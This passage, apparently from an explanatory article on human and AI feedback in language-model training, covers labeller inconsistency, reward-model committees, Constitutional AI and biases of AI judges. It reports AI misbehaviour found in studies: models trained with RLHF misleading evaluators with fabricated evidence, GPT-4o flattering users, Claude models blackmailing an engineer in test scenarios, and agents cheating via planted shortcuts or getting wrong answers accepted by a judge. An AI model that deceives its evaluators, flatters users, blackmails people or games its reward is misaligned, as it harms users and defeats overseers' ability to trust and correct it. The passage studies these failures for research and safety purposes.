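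How common the problem is depends on which pairs one counts. In the main analysis, 136 of 683 near-duplicate pairs in PRISM (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. An appendix gives 55% for a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, but that pool probably includes different answers to the same prompt, which a consistent person might score differently, so 20% is the safer estimate. Both datasets also use 100-point scores, and people are usually more consistent when they compare two outputs.

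PluriHarms compared labellers' scores for three pairs of prompts, each pair making the same request in different words. In 71% of 281 cases, the labeller's two scores were within 15 points of each other, and in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One labeller gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a rephrased version. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and those choices are open to dispute.

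The averages across labellers are more informative than the extreme cases. For two of the three pairs, the averages for the two wordings were almost identical (6.2 and 6.2, and 48.2 and 49.3), so the individual swings cancelled out. For the reactor pair, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. The wording shifted the group as a whole, so hiring more labellers would not have corrected the difference.

### The result on harm verdicts

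The most striking number in the paper comes from a different measure. Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and kept only the assignments on which all three agreed. For each labeller $a$ and theme $t$ with at least five scored prompts, they computed

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t}=\frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s scores within theme } t}{\text{average variance of } a\text{'s scores in random sets of the same size}}.$$

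A ratio near 1 means that a prompt's theme does not help predict how the labeller will score it. Labellers below the median on this ratio rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than those above it. Removing the high-inconsistency labellers changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers conclude that inconsistency makes verdicts more permissive instead of cancelling out, so giving every labeller an equal vote biases the results towards permissiveness.

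However, the ratio doesn't measure whether people change their minds. A labeller might score a question about privacy law at 5 and a request for a stranger's home address at 95. Her scores would vary widely within the privacy theme because she distinguishes between requests, even if she gave the same scores again next week. A labeller who objects to anything involving private data gets a low ratio and a high average score, so part of the link between consistency and strictness may come from how the ratio is calculated. The 18.6% shows that harm verdicts depend heavily on who sits on the panel, but it is weaker evidence that unstable labellers distort those verdicts.

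A simulation in the appendix drew panels of five labellers. Using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. It is unclear how these counts relate to the 18.6%. The study also leaves open whether filtering or reweighting labellers would improve a reward model.

Age, education, income and political views explained little of why some people were more inconsistent than others, so a developer can't use them to screen out inconsistent labelers at recruitment. A developer can instead test for inconsistency directly and cheaply by repeating items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between and 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, 500 repeats in a 10,000-judgment project add $250 to a budget of $5,000.

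### A committee of reward models as a check

Another approach compares human labels with models' judgments. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) did this in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, using Anthropic's public preference data, which Bai and colleagues had collected in 2022. They counted how many of eight reward models with high scores on RewardBench agreed with each human label. All eight agreed with 37% of the labels, four to seven with another 37%, one to three with 19%, and none with 7%.

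Some of the rejected labels are plainly wrong. In one case, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the labeller preferred a reply that suggested asking the dog over one that recommended a bed and toys. To see how typical this was, Yeh and colleagues had three people relabel 160 pairs, 40 from each level of agreement, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options. Among the pairs where no model had agreed with the original label and the new majority also opposed it, 64% were plainly mislabelled. This figure is rough because it is based on at most 40 pairs.

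Such a committee may not be a reliable standard of truth. The models learned their preferences from other labelled data, and a high RewardBench score means that they agree with yet another set of labels. If all that data favours a certain style, the eight models will all make the same mistake, just as labellers can. They also have to rank any two outputs, even when both are terrible. The people who relabelled the harmlessness data often chose "both are bad", and for those pairs the committee's preference means very little. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that top-ranked reward models may not match what people prefer.

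Yeh and colleagues used their committee of reward models to clean the dataset. They flipped labels that no model agreed with and removed low-agreement pairs from the harmlessness data. A model trained on the cleaned data did at least as well as one trained on the original data for 77 of 100 test prompts. But OpenAI's GPT-4o judged that comparison and another reward model scored the full test set, so neither result shows that people would prefer the new model. The committee is more useful for choosing which labels to recheck. Yeh and colleagues suggest asking labellers to recheck a label when every model disagrees with it, which leaves the decision with a person.

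### Leanings that labellers share

Averaging doesn't remove a preference that labellers share, just as it doesn't remove the shared errors described in the previous section. Suppose labellers slightly prefer longer answers, so that each picks the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. A majority vote of five labellers will pick the longer answer 59% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 will pick it about 84% of the time. Adding labels makes the slight preference much more consistent, and a policy can then follow it.

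People's preference for longer answers is partly reasonable. *DecipherPref* (2023), an analysis of human preference judgments, found that the most favoured qualities varied by task, while excessive brevity was consistently among the least favoured. The preference becomes a problem when training rewards length for its own sake. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which the reward model was trained on votes from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, and the policy learned to write long answers of lower quality.

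A confident tone affects judgments of fact as well as of style. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used language models to write outputs that varied in assertiveness and complexity. They found that assertiveness skewed how often people thought they saw factual errors. Asking labellers to mark errors instead of stating a general preference therefore doesn't fully remove the effect. They also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive.

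Formatting and opening words plausibly work similarly. Headings and bullet points make an answer look organised regardless of its content, and an opening such as "Great question" sets a friendly tone. But not everyone likes the same style. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traced most of the disagreements in the preference data it studied to factors such as underspecified tasks and response style. Where tastes differ this much, some of the labellers' leanings will cancel out.

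The most obviously harmful bias in human labels is a preference for sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. A user who asks whether to quit a job may rate an encouraging answer higher than a cautious one, even if the cautious one would serve them better.

Developers can measure labellers' preference for a feature by varying it while keeping the content fixed, as Hosking and colleagues did with tone. If answers with the same facts win more often with bullet points than without, the difference in win rate estimates how much labellers favour bullet points. Balancing the training pairs on a feature, as DeepSeek-AI did for length, reduces the model's incentive to overuse it. But balancing can also remove a useful signal, since some longer answers are better because they cover more.

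### Errors the labeller cannot see

Labellers can also miss errors because they lack the time or the material to check for them. Wen and colleagues tested what happens when a policy trains on rewards that share these limits. In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters answered a two-option question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. In the other task, a model of the same size wrote a program to solve a puzzle. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

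For the questions, the researchers trained with two reward models. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
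|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely raised the share of correct outputs. The trained model defended wrong answers with more convincing fabricated evidence and with arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all the evaluators' tests. The evaluators weren't putting in less effort, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong outputs misled people far less.

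A later reanalysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how far this generalises. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward models in the question task never saw the passage. The policy saw only a fragment of it, and by GPT-4o's assessment 86% to 88% of the fragments didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When they reran the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time. The model had little chance of finding the right answer and no reward for doing so, so it could only improve its arguments.

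They then reran the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage and using a newer base model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The original study's first author defended the missing passage as realistic, since human judges in earlier work hadn't had the full text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids. For the programming task, they found that the training code cut off about a third of the prompts, but they didn't rerun that experiment. They also didn't repeat the study with human evaluators.

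The original result is still a warning about judges who can't check claims. If the reward doesn't distinguish a true claim from a convincing one, training will favour the convincing one. But the size of the effect in the table is weak evidence about ordinary training with adequate information. Labellers need the source passages and enough time to use them. To judge an agent's work, they need the record of what it did as well as its final summary.

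### GPT-4o in April 2025

User ratings contributed to a visible failure in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a GPT-4o update that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company started to withdraw it three days later. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

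The second, more detailed account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also favour agreeable replies. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no figure for how much the ratings contributed, so the episode doesn't show that they alone caused the problem.

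The offline evaluations OpenAI ran before deployment looked good, but none tracked sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. The user trial was a poor safeguard because, like the new reward, it relied on users' immediate approval, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on both.

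OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and said behaviour problems could block a launch even when metrics look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and try some updates with volunteers first. It was revising how it used feedback in training to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. A person who has followed bad advice may give a more informative rating a month later than right after reading it, but that rating arrives late and depends on many things besides the reply.

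### Disagreement as noise or as information

When labellers disagree, a developer can treat the minority labels as errors or keep them as evidence that people want different things. One reason to treat them as errors is that many are oversights, as discussions in the 2020 summarisation study suggested. Training a model on inconsistent scores, such as one person's ratings of 10 and 100 for the same greeting, also helps nobody. Filtering takes little work, and it seems to have worked well for HelpSteer2.

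The opposing case is that discarding disagreement removes examples where people really want different things. When Yeh and colleagues examined pairs on which their own three labellers disagreed, only 2% of the disagreement came from mislabelling. Different thresholds for what counts as good enough accounted for 37%, different criteria for 29% and subjective questions for 28%. In *PluriHarms*, methods tailored to individual labellers predicted harm scores significantly better than methods based on consensus. If disagreement were pure noise, knowing who gave a score wouldn't help predict it. Some of the gain may come from labellers' habits in using the scale. The labellers were also all in the United States and judged English prompts, so the study doesn't show how much views differ around the world.

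Majority labels also hide disagreement. Suppose 70% of people find a joke harmless and 30% find it degrading. The majority label is "harmless", the same as if everyone agreed, so training on it does not discourage a policy from telling the joke. When labels concern harm, the minority may be the people the joke is about.

Showing labellers the same items twice can reveal how much of their disagreement is stable and how much comes from inconsistent choices. Suppose two labellers agree on 73% of comparisons. If each also agrees with their own earlier choice only 73% of the time, inconsistency could explain all of the disagreement. But if each repeats their own choice 95% of the time, most of the disagreement is stable, and filtering it out removes real differences between the labellers. Interviews or clearer definitions can then separate differences in values from different readings of the question.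 Ghafouri and colleagues recommend this order, and consider methods that represent several viewpoints appropriate once the responses have passed such tests.

Knowing that a disagreement is about values doesn't settle what the model should do. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that a single default can't capture every preference, and it planned to let users choose between several personalities. That works for tone or length, but much less well for harm to third parties, because the person choosing the setting isn't the one harmed. Adapting a model to each user's approval also brings back the incentive to flatter that OpenAI had just tried to remove.

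## How is AI feedback produced?

A developer that has decided whose view a model should follow can write that decision down and have a language model apply it to every output. In the 2022 paper *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic tried this for harmlessness and called its list of instructions a constitution. The researchers argued that anyone who builds a general AI system ends up choosing principles to govern it, even if those principles are only implicit in tens of thousands of labels that nobody can summarise.

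### Constitutional AI

The researchers started with a model they had trained only to be helpful, using human feedback, so it often complied with harmful requests. They then trained it to be harmless in two stages.

In the first stage, the model rewrote its own answers. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model recommended an app. The researchers then asked it to point out anything harmful or illegal in its reply, and it answered that the hack would invade the neighbour's privacy. When they told it to rewrite the reply, the new version advised against the hack. The researchers sampled four rounds of critique and revision for each of 182,831 prompts, about a quarter of them written by people, using one of 16 written principles chosen at random each round. They then trained a fresh copy of the underlying language model on the revised replies, mixed with ordinary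 helpful answers.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revised replies were generally less harmful. Large models did almost as well when they revised replies without writing a critique first.

The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model from the first stage wrote two replies to each harmful prompt, and a separate feedback model judged which was better according to a randomly drawn principle. Under one principle, the better reply was the one that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. The researchers kept 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people still supplied 43% of the labels. They then trained a preference model (another name for a reward model) on both sets and used its scores as the reward.

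Written principles are easy to change. After too much training, some models became harsh with users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies. The researchers reworded the principles to discourage overreaction, and the replies seemed to improve. With human labels, the same correction would have required new instructions and another round of labelling.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting model more harmless than one trained on human labels for harm, but the test favoured the new model. Workers had produced those labels by choosing the more harmless reply, which was often the evasive one. In the final test, workers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, and avoiding evasion was one of the new method's stated goals. The result therefore reflects the change in instructions as well as the switch from human to AI labels.

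### What Anthropic has disclosed since

Anthropic has trained its Claude models with later versions of this method since 2023. The current document, *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), replaced a list of standalone principles with an explanation of how Claude should behave and why, but it keeps fixed rules for a few high-stakes cases, such as help with biological weapons. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), on Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws*, say it is 20,000 words long and discuss its use in both supervised and reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the document to write training conversations and replies and to rank possible replies, and all of this data can be used to train later versions of Claude. Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement how much of the training data comes from this process.

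A 20,000-word constitution is harder to include in every comparison than one short principle. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one solution, which the researchers used for supervised training. They split the constitution into sections and had Claude write situations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. Claude drafted a reply, then rewrote it with the relevant section in view. The researchers then tested the trained models in fictional scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior, such as blackmailing an engineer. Models trained on the rewritten replies misbehaved about 1% of the time, compared with 19% when the researchers skipped the rewrite.

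Using an AI judge only as a filter was much less effective. In a related experiment, the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the judge confirmed that the assistant had resisted temptation. Training on these lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Filtering with Anthropic's preference model did even worse, probably because that model was a poor guide to good behaviour in such situations. Unlike filtering, which only selects among a model's existing replies, rewriting can add reasoning that none of them contained.

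### From two answers to a probability

To get a comparison from a language model, a developer writes a prompt with instructions, the task and two answers labelled "A" and "B", ending where the label of the better answer should come next. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the developer takes the probabilities of "A" and "B" and rescales them to add up to 1. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, did this with the labels "1" and "2". They ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, because models can favour an answer for its position.

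Take the earlier request for help with a complaint to a landlord, where one reply is a finished letter and the other asks two questions first. The judge might return these probabilities:

| Order | Probability of "A" | Probability of "B" | Rescaled probability for the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter is A | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80 |
| Letter is B | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.36 / 0.90 = 0.40 |

Each order alone gives a clear verdict, but the two verdicts contradict each other. The average is 0.60, a slight preference for the letter.

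The developer can round 0.60 to a hard label, "the letter wins", or keep it as a soft label. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a soft label of 0.60 trains the reward model to score the letter ln(0.60/0.40) ≈ 0.41 higher than the questions. A hard label sets no target gap, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. In *Constitutional AI*, soft labels gave much better results than hard ones.

### Judges that reason before they answer

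A judge can also write out its reasoning before scoring the answers. Lee and colleagues asked the model to explain which answer was better, then added the explanation to the prompt and read off the probabilities as before. This usually brought the labels slightly closer to human ones.

Reasoning also makes the judge's probabilities less informative. Once the explanation concludes that A is better, the probability of "A" is nearly 100%, even if the decision was close. *Constitutional AI* found that models trained on such labels gave more extreme responses, so it limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. A verdict of 98% then becomes 60%, and the target gap in reward shrinks from 3.9 to 0.41. This limit removes the false confidence, but it also removes most of the difference between close decisions and obvious ones.

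Sampling several explanations and averaging the results should recover some of that difference, but the evidence is mixed. Averaging five samples slightly improved accuracy in *Constitutional AI*, while Lee and colleagues found that averaging reduced agreement with human labels.

Both projects used general-purpose models as judges. Zhong and colleagues also describe models trained specifically to judge, some of them in repeated rounds on synthetic pairs of answers, with written reasoning and verdicts. Writing out the reasoning takes extra computation, but a developer can read it when a verdict looks wrong. Errors in the reasoning don't prove that the verdict is wrong, though, since the faulty critiques in *Constitutional AI* show that a poor explanation can accompany a good result.

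### Scoring each output during training

In the methods described so far, the judge labels pairs of outputs before reinforcement learning begins, and a reward model learns to predict those labels. The judge doesn't run during reinforcement learning, so using a large one is practical. But the reward model learns from the initial policy's outputs, so it becomes less reliable as the policy changes.

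Lee and colleagues tried removing the reward model and having the judge score each new output from 1 to 10. They took the average over the judge's probabilities,

$$s=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i),$$

and rescaled it to run from −1 to 1. If the judge gives probabilities of 0.2 to a score of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, then $s$ = 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1, which a linear rescaling turns into a reward of 0.36.

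For summaries, human evaluators preferred the policy trained on direct scores to the starting model 74% of the time, compared with 68% for a policy trained through a reward model with a judge of the same size. When the two trained policies were compared head-to-head, evaluators preferred the direct version 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have lost information when it learned from the judge, and that it may have become outdated as the policy changed, but the experiment can't separate these explanations. In the dialogue task, the judge was the same model as the starting policy, and evaluators still preferred the trained version 66% of the time.

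AI feedback can also come from a yes-or-no question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems and had it judge its own solutions. They asked it "Is the answer correct?" and used the logarithm of the probability of "Yes" as the reward. The model's accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training with the answer key.

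This worked on problems that the model could already partly solve. For harder tasks, the developer can show the judge a reference answer, so that it compares two answers instead of solving the problem itself. A judge can recognise that "half the voters" matches a reference answer of "50%", while a program that compares text would report a mismatch. When Rentschler and Roberts trained for much longer, the policy learned to get wrong answers accepted, but showing the judge the correct answer for just 1% of prompts largely prevented this.

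### Building a reward from a rubric

Many tasks have no single reference answer but do have requirements for a good answer. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents rubric rewards as a way to extend reinforcement learning to these tasks, using the same kind of AI judge that developers already had for comparisons and evaluations. An expert can write the rubric, or a model can draft it from the task and any source documents.

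Suppose a user wants a short letter to a landlord about heating that failed on 3 January. The model writes: "Dear Ms Hale, The heating in my flat has been off since 3 January. Please repair it as soon as possible. Kind regards, Tom Reed." The judge grades it as follows:

| Criterion | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the fault and when it began | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Asks for the repair by a specific date | 3 | 0 | 0 |
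| Stays polite | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Has fewer than 120 words | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The reward is 5/8 = 0.625. With equal weights it would be 0.75, and with the original weights but half credit for "as soon as possible" it would be 0.81. Whoever writes the rubric chooses the weights and whether to give partial credit, and each choice changes what the policy learns. The last criterion doesn't need a judge, since a program can count words more reliably.

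How the pipeline combines the scores matters too. Rentschler and Roberts also ask several questions at once, and with a single judge their reward is

$$r=\sum_k w_k \log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of the desired answer to question $k$ and $w_k$ its weight. Say the judge gives the letter's four criteria probabilities of 0.95, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.99. The weighted average of these is 0.63, close to the score above. The sum of weighted logarithms is −7.2, and the missing date accounts for 96% of it. If the judge became surer that the date was missing and lowered 0.10 to 0.01, the average would barely move, to 0.60, but the logarithmic reward would fall to −14.1. Logarithms thus make it hard to compensate for one clear failure with good marks elsewhere. That suits a requirement such as "gives the right dose" better than one such as "stays polite".

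Developers can also learn a rubric from existing preference labels. Liu and colleagues show in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that if a reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting it to comparisons amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two outputs' features. If the features are rubric scores, the regression estimates each criterion's weight. Suppose labellers compare letters that differ on only one criterion, and they choose the letter with a deadline 80% of the time and the letter under 120 words 60% of the time. The weights are then ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 and ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41, so the deadline counts about 3.4 times as much. A model can propose the criteria by explaining why labellers preferred one output to another, and the developer can keep those that predict labels on pairs set aside for testing.

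A learned rubric picks up the labellers' biases, including any preference for long or confident responses. But it lists them as weighted criteria, so a developer who finds a large weight on bullet points can delete that criterion. This is harder with an ordinary reward model, which spreads the same preference across millions of parameters.

### Finer scores from the same judge

When a judge grades long pieces of work in whole numbers, many get the same grade. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' attempts at command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench V2 benchmark, and whole-number scores tied in 27% of comparisons. Under GRPO, when a good and a bad attempt tie, the scores give the policy no reason to favor the good one.

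Kwok and colleagues avoid ties by averaging over the judge's probabilities, as Lee and colleagues had done, and add two further averages. In simplified notation, an attempt's score is

$$R=\operatorname{mean}_{c,k}\big(s_{c,k}\big),\qquad s_{c,k}=\sum_{g} v_g\,P_{c,k}(g).$$

Here $P_{c,k}(g)$ is the probability that the judge assigns to grade $g$ when it evaluates the attempt against criterion $c$ for the $k$-th time, and $v_g$ is the numerical value of that grade. The mean runs over all criteria and repeated evaluations. The prompt uses letters for the grades because the method uses the probability of a single token for each grade.

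In one example, an agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. It checked its output against the original database in only one of its two attempts. The researchers scored this pair of attempts 100 times with each method.

| Scoring method | Correct attempt higher | Tie | Wrong attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Average over 5 grades | 69 | 0 | 31 |
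| Average over 20 grades | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The finer scores also introduced errors that the whole-number scores had avoided. If the 88 ties were broken by coin toss, the whole-number judge would pick the correct attempt about 56 times, so the finer scores raised the count from about 56 to 69 or 77. Averages over many different pairs are more representative. Across 200 sampled trajectories, one finer score picked the better attempt 74.7% of the time, about as often as the average of 16 whole-number scores. Averaging 16 finer scores raised accuracy to 77.5%. As with extra human labels, averaging more scores does not remove bias, so the gains level off.

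Splitting the judgment into criteria also helped. The researchers asked separately whether an attempt met the specification, whether its output had the expected format and whether its logs were free of errors. Each question alone gave 75.2% to 76.4% accuracy, and combining them gave 78.3%.

Kwok and colleagues then used the scores as rewards. On mathematics problems, a policy's early attempts may all be wrong, which leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from. Adding a score for the quality of the reasoning gave these attempts different rewards, and training reached the same accuracy in about 10% fewer steps. On a simulated robot task, the policy learned 1.8 times as efficiently and ended with a success rate of 76% instead of 69%. Both experiments added the judge's score to a programmatic reward, so they don't show that the score could replace one.

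The researchers also propose using the score to measure an agent's progress. Its rank correlation with the order of the steps was 0.85 on successful attempts and 0.77 on failed ones, so a rising score by itself is weak evidence that an agent will succeed.

### What people still supply, and what it costs

An AI judge moves human work to a different part of the pipeline.

| Form of AI feedback | Human input | When the judge runs |
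|---|---|---|
| Comparison under written principles | Principles and sample judgments | Before training, on each pair |
| Direct score | Scoring instructions | During training, on each attempt |
| Comparison with a reference | A trusted answer for each task | During training, on each attempt |
| Written rubric | Criteria and weights, or a review of a model's draft | During training, on each attempt |
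| Learned rubric | Preference labels | During training, on each attempt |

All of these forms also need some human labels to check the judge. *Constitutional AI* tested its feedback models on 438 comparisons that researchers had written and ranked. Lee and colleagues used an off-the-shelf model as their judge, but they chose the wording of its prompts by measuring agreement with human labels on 3,000 to 4,000 examples per task.

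Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. That estimate covers short texts that the judge labels once. Direct scoring requires a judgment of every attempt throughout training, and the extra averaging multiplies the number of judgments further. To rank attempts, Kwok and colleagues arrange them in a random ring and compare each with its two neighbours, then compare all of them with a few of the leaders. For 16 attempts and two leaders, this takes 45 comparisons instead of the 120 needed for every pair. With three criteria and eight repeats, their standard settings for choosing the best attempt, those 45 comparisons become 1,080 evaluations for a single task. With rubrics, an expert spends time on each task only once, however many attempts the judge then grades.

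Developers' reports usually name their sources of feedback but don't make clear how much each contributes to the final model. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the size of its AI-labelled helpfulness set, and *Nemotron 3 Super* counts verifiers and datasets, but neither number measures influence on the policy. Kutasov and colleagues, who are more specific than most, report that the vast majority of the data Anthropic used to train Claude 4 for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness came from ordinary chat and contained no agentic tool use. They now think this gap was largely responsible for the model's blackmail in their tests. Adding tool definitions to the existing harmlessness tasks substantially reduced such behaviour, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

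## How far can AI judges be trusted?

Developers often support their choice of AI judge with an agreement rate. This rate may compare the judge's verdicts with its own verdicts on a second run, with another judge's verdicts, or with human labels or known answers. Only the last comparison directly tests whether the verdicts are right, and even then some of the labels may be wrong.

### Consistent judges and accurate judges

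*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated their verdicts almost perfectly, with a test–retest reliability of at least 0.95, but they were the two judges most swayed by the order of the answers. High repeatability was easy to reach because the study set the temperature (the randomness in sampling) to zero. Earlier work cited in the paper found that judges gave the same verdict over 95% of the time at a temperature of zero, but as little as 70% of the time at a temperature of 1.

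Agreement with reference labels depended on the kind of question. MT-Bench records which of two answers human experts preferred, while JudgeBench records which answer is objectively correct. These are the kappa values for five of the judges:

| Judge | Released | Expert preference (MT-Bench) | Correctness (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
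| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Newer models judge correctness far better than GPT-4o did, so pessimistic results from 2023 and 2024 no longer describe the best judges. Judging of preferences has hardly improved, probably because people disagree about them. A judge can't agree with individual people much more closely than those people agree with one another, and agreement among InstructGPT's labellers had a kappa of only about 0.46. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on preferences and twentieth on correctness, so a developer can't choose a judge for one kind of task by its score on the other.

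Raw agreement on MT-Bench looked much better, at 79% to 85%. Chance agreement can't account for all of the difference, although Norman and colleagues attribute it to that. With two equally common answers, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70, well above the best judge's 0.51. The raw figure excludes pairs that people called ties, and kappa probably includes them, so much of the difference may come from judges picking a winner where people saw a tie.

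### Order of presentation

According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), early work in 2023 reported that AI judges agreed closely with people but were biased towards answers in a particular position, longer answers and their own outputs.

Two metrics measure the effect of answer order. The flip rate is the share of comparisons in which the verdict changes when the two answers swap places. The net lean is how far one position's share of wins is from 50%. A judge that wrongly picks the first answer half the time and the second answer the other half has a high flip rate but no net lean, so a low net lean doesn't prove that order is harmless.

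In Norman and colleagues' tests, the net lean ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19 points for Qwen 3 8B, which favored one position about 69% of the time. GPT-5.4 still leaned by 8 points. Flip rates are often larger. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistent verdicts in 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for the older Llama 3 8B. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot replies that contain advertising, found an average flip rate of 31% across eight judges, with none below 24%.

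The same model can respond quite differently to answer order on another task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small study, GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, it mostly preferred the second. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lean of only 4 points in Norman and colleagues' tests, but in *BayesJudge* it chose the second position in 794 of the 795 comparisons where it chose the same position in both orders. Developers therefore have to measure order effects with their own prompts and tasks.

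*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) had AI judges decide which of two texts was easier for students to understand, and compared their choices with teachers' choices. The order in which the texts were shown mattered mostly when the two were close. Many of the choices that flip when the order is swapped are therefore near-ties, where a wrong choice does little harm. But a single policy's attempts at the same task may often be close in quality, so order could matter more in training than on a benchmark with clear winners.

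The usual remedy is to judge the pair in both orders and average the results, as in the example of the landlord letter. This raised consistency from roughly 60% to 85% in an earlier study cited by Norman and colleagues, but it doubles the cost. Developers can also train the judge itself to ignore order. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that rewards a judge both for correct verdicts and for verdicts that stay the same in both orders.

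### Length, tone and leniency

Norman and colleagues measured length bias by correlating the difference in length between two answers with the judge's verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, whereas papers from 2023 had reported large effects. This is encouraging for ordinary answers, but the test used a single set of instructions and couldn't separate length from quality. A judge could reward padding in some cases and miss useful detail in others, and the correlation would still be near zero. A more direct test is to lengthen an answer without adding information and see whether its score rises.

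A developer can run a similar test for confident style by repeating Hosking and colleagues' experiment with an AI judge, planting the same known error in a hesitant and a confident version of one answer. There is reason to expect some effect, since wording can sway models even when the right answer is beyond dispute. In an experiment on mathematical comparisons described in the survey of reward modeling, words such as "more" or "less" in the question pushed models towards the matching answer.

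Leniency is easiest to see when two judges grade the same work. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts that raised the public test score without producing a better model. Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then decided whether each agent had cheated. One task had no pattern to learn, so any score reliably above chance was suspicious. Claude Opus 4.6 found cheating in 11.7% of these runs and GPT-5.4 in 21.0%, because they had different thresholds for how large a gain could be luck. A numerical threshold in the instructions would probably bring their results closer together.

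The effect of a judge's leniency on training depends on the form of the reward. If a judge adds half a point to every attempt in a GRPO group, the group's mean also rises by half a point, so the advantages stay the same. With pass-or-fail verdicts, a lenient judge produces false positives by passing some attempts that should fail.

### Preference for its own text

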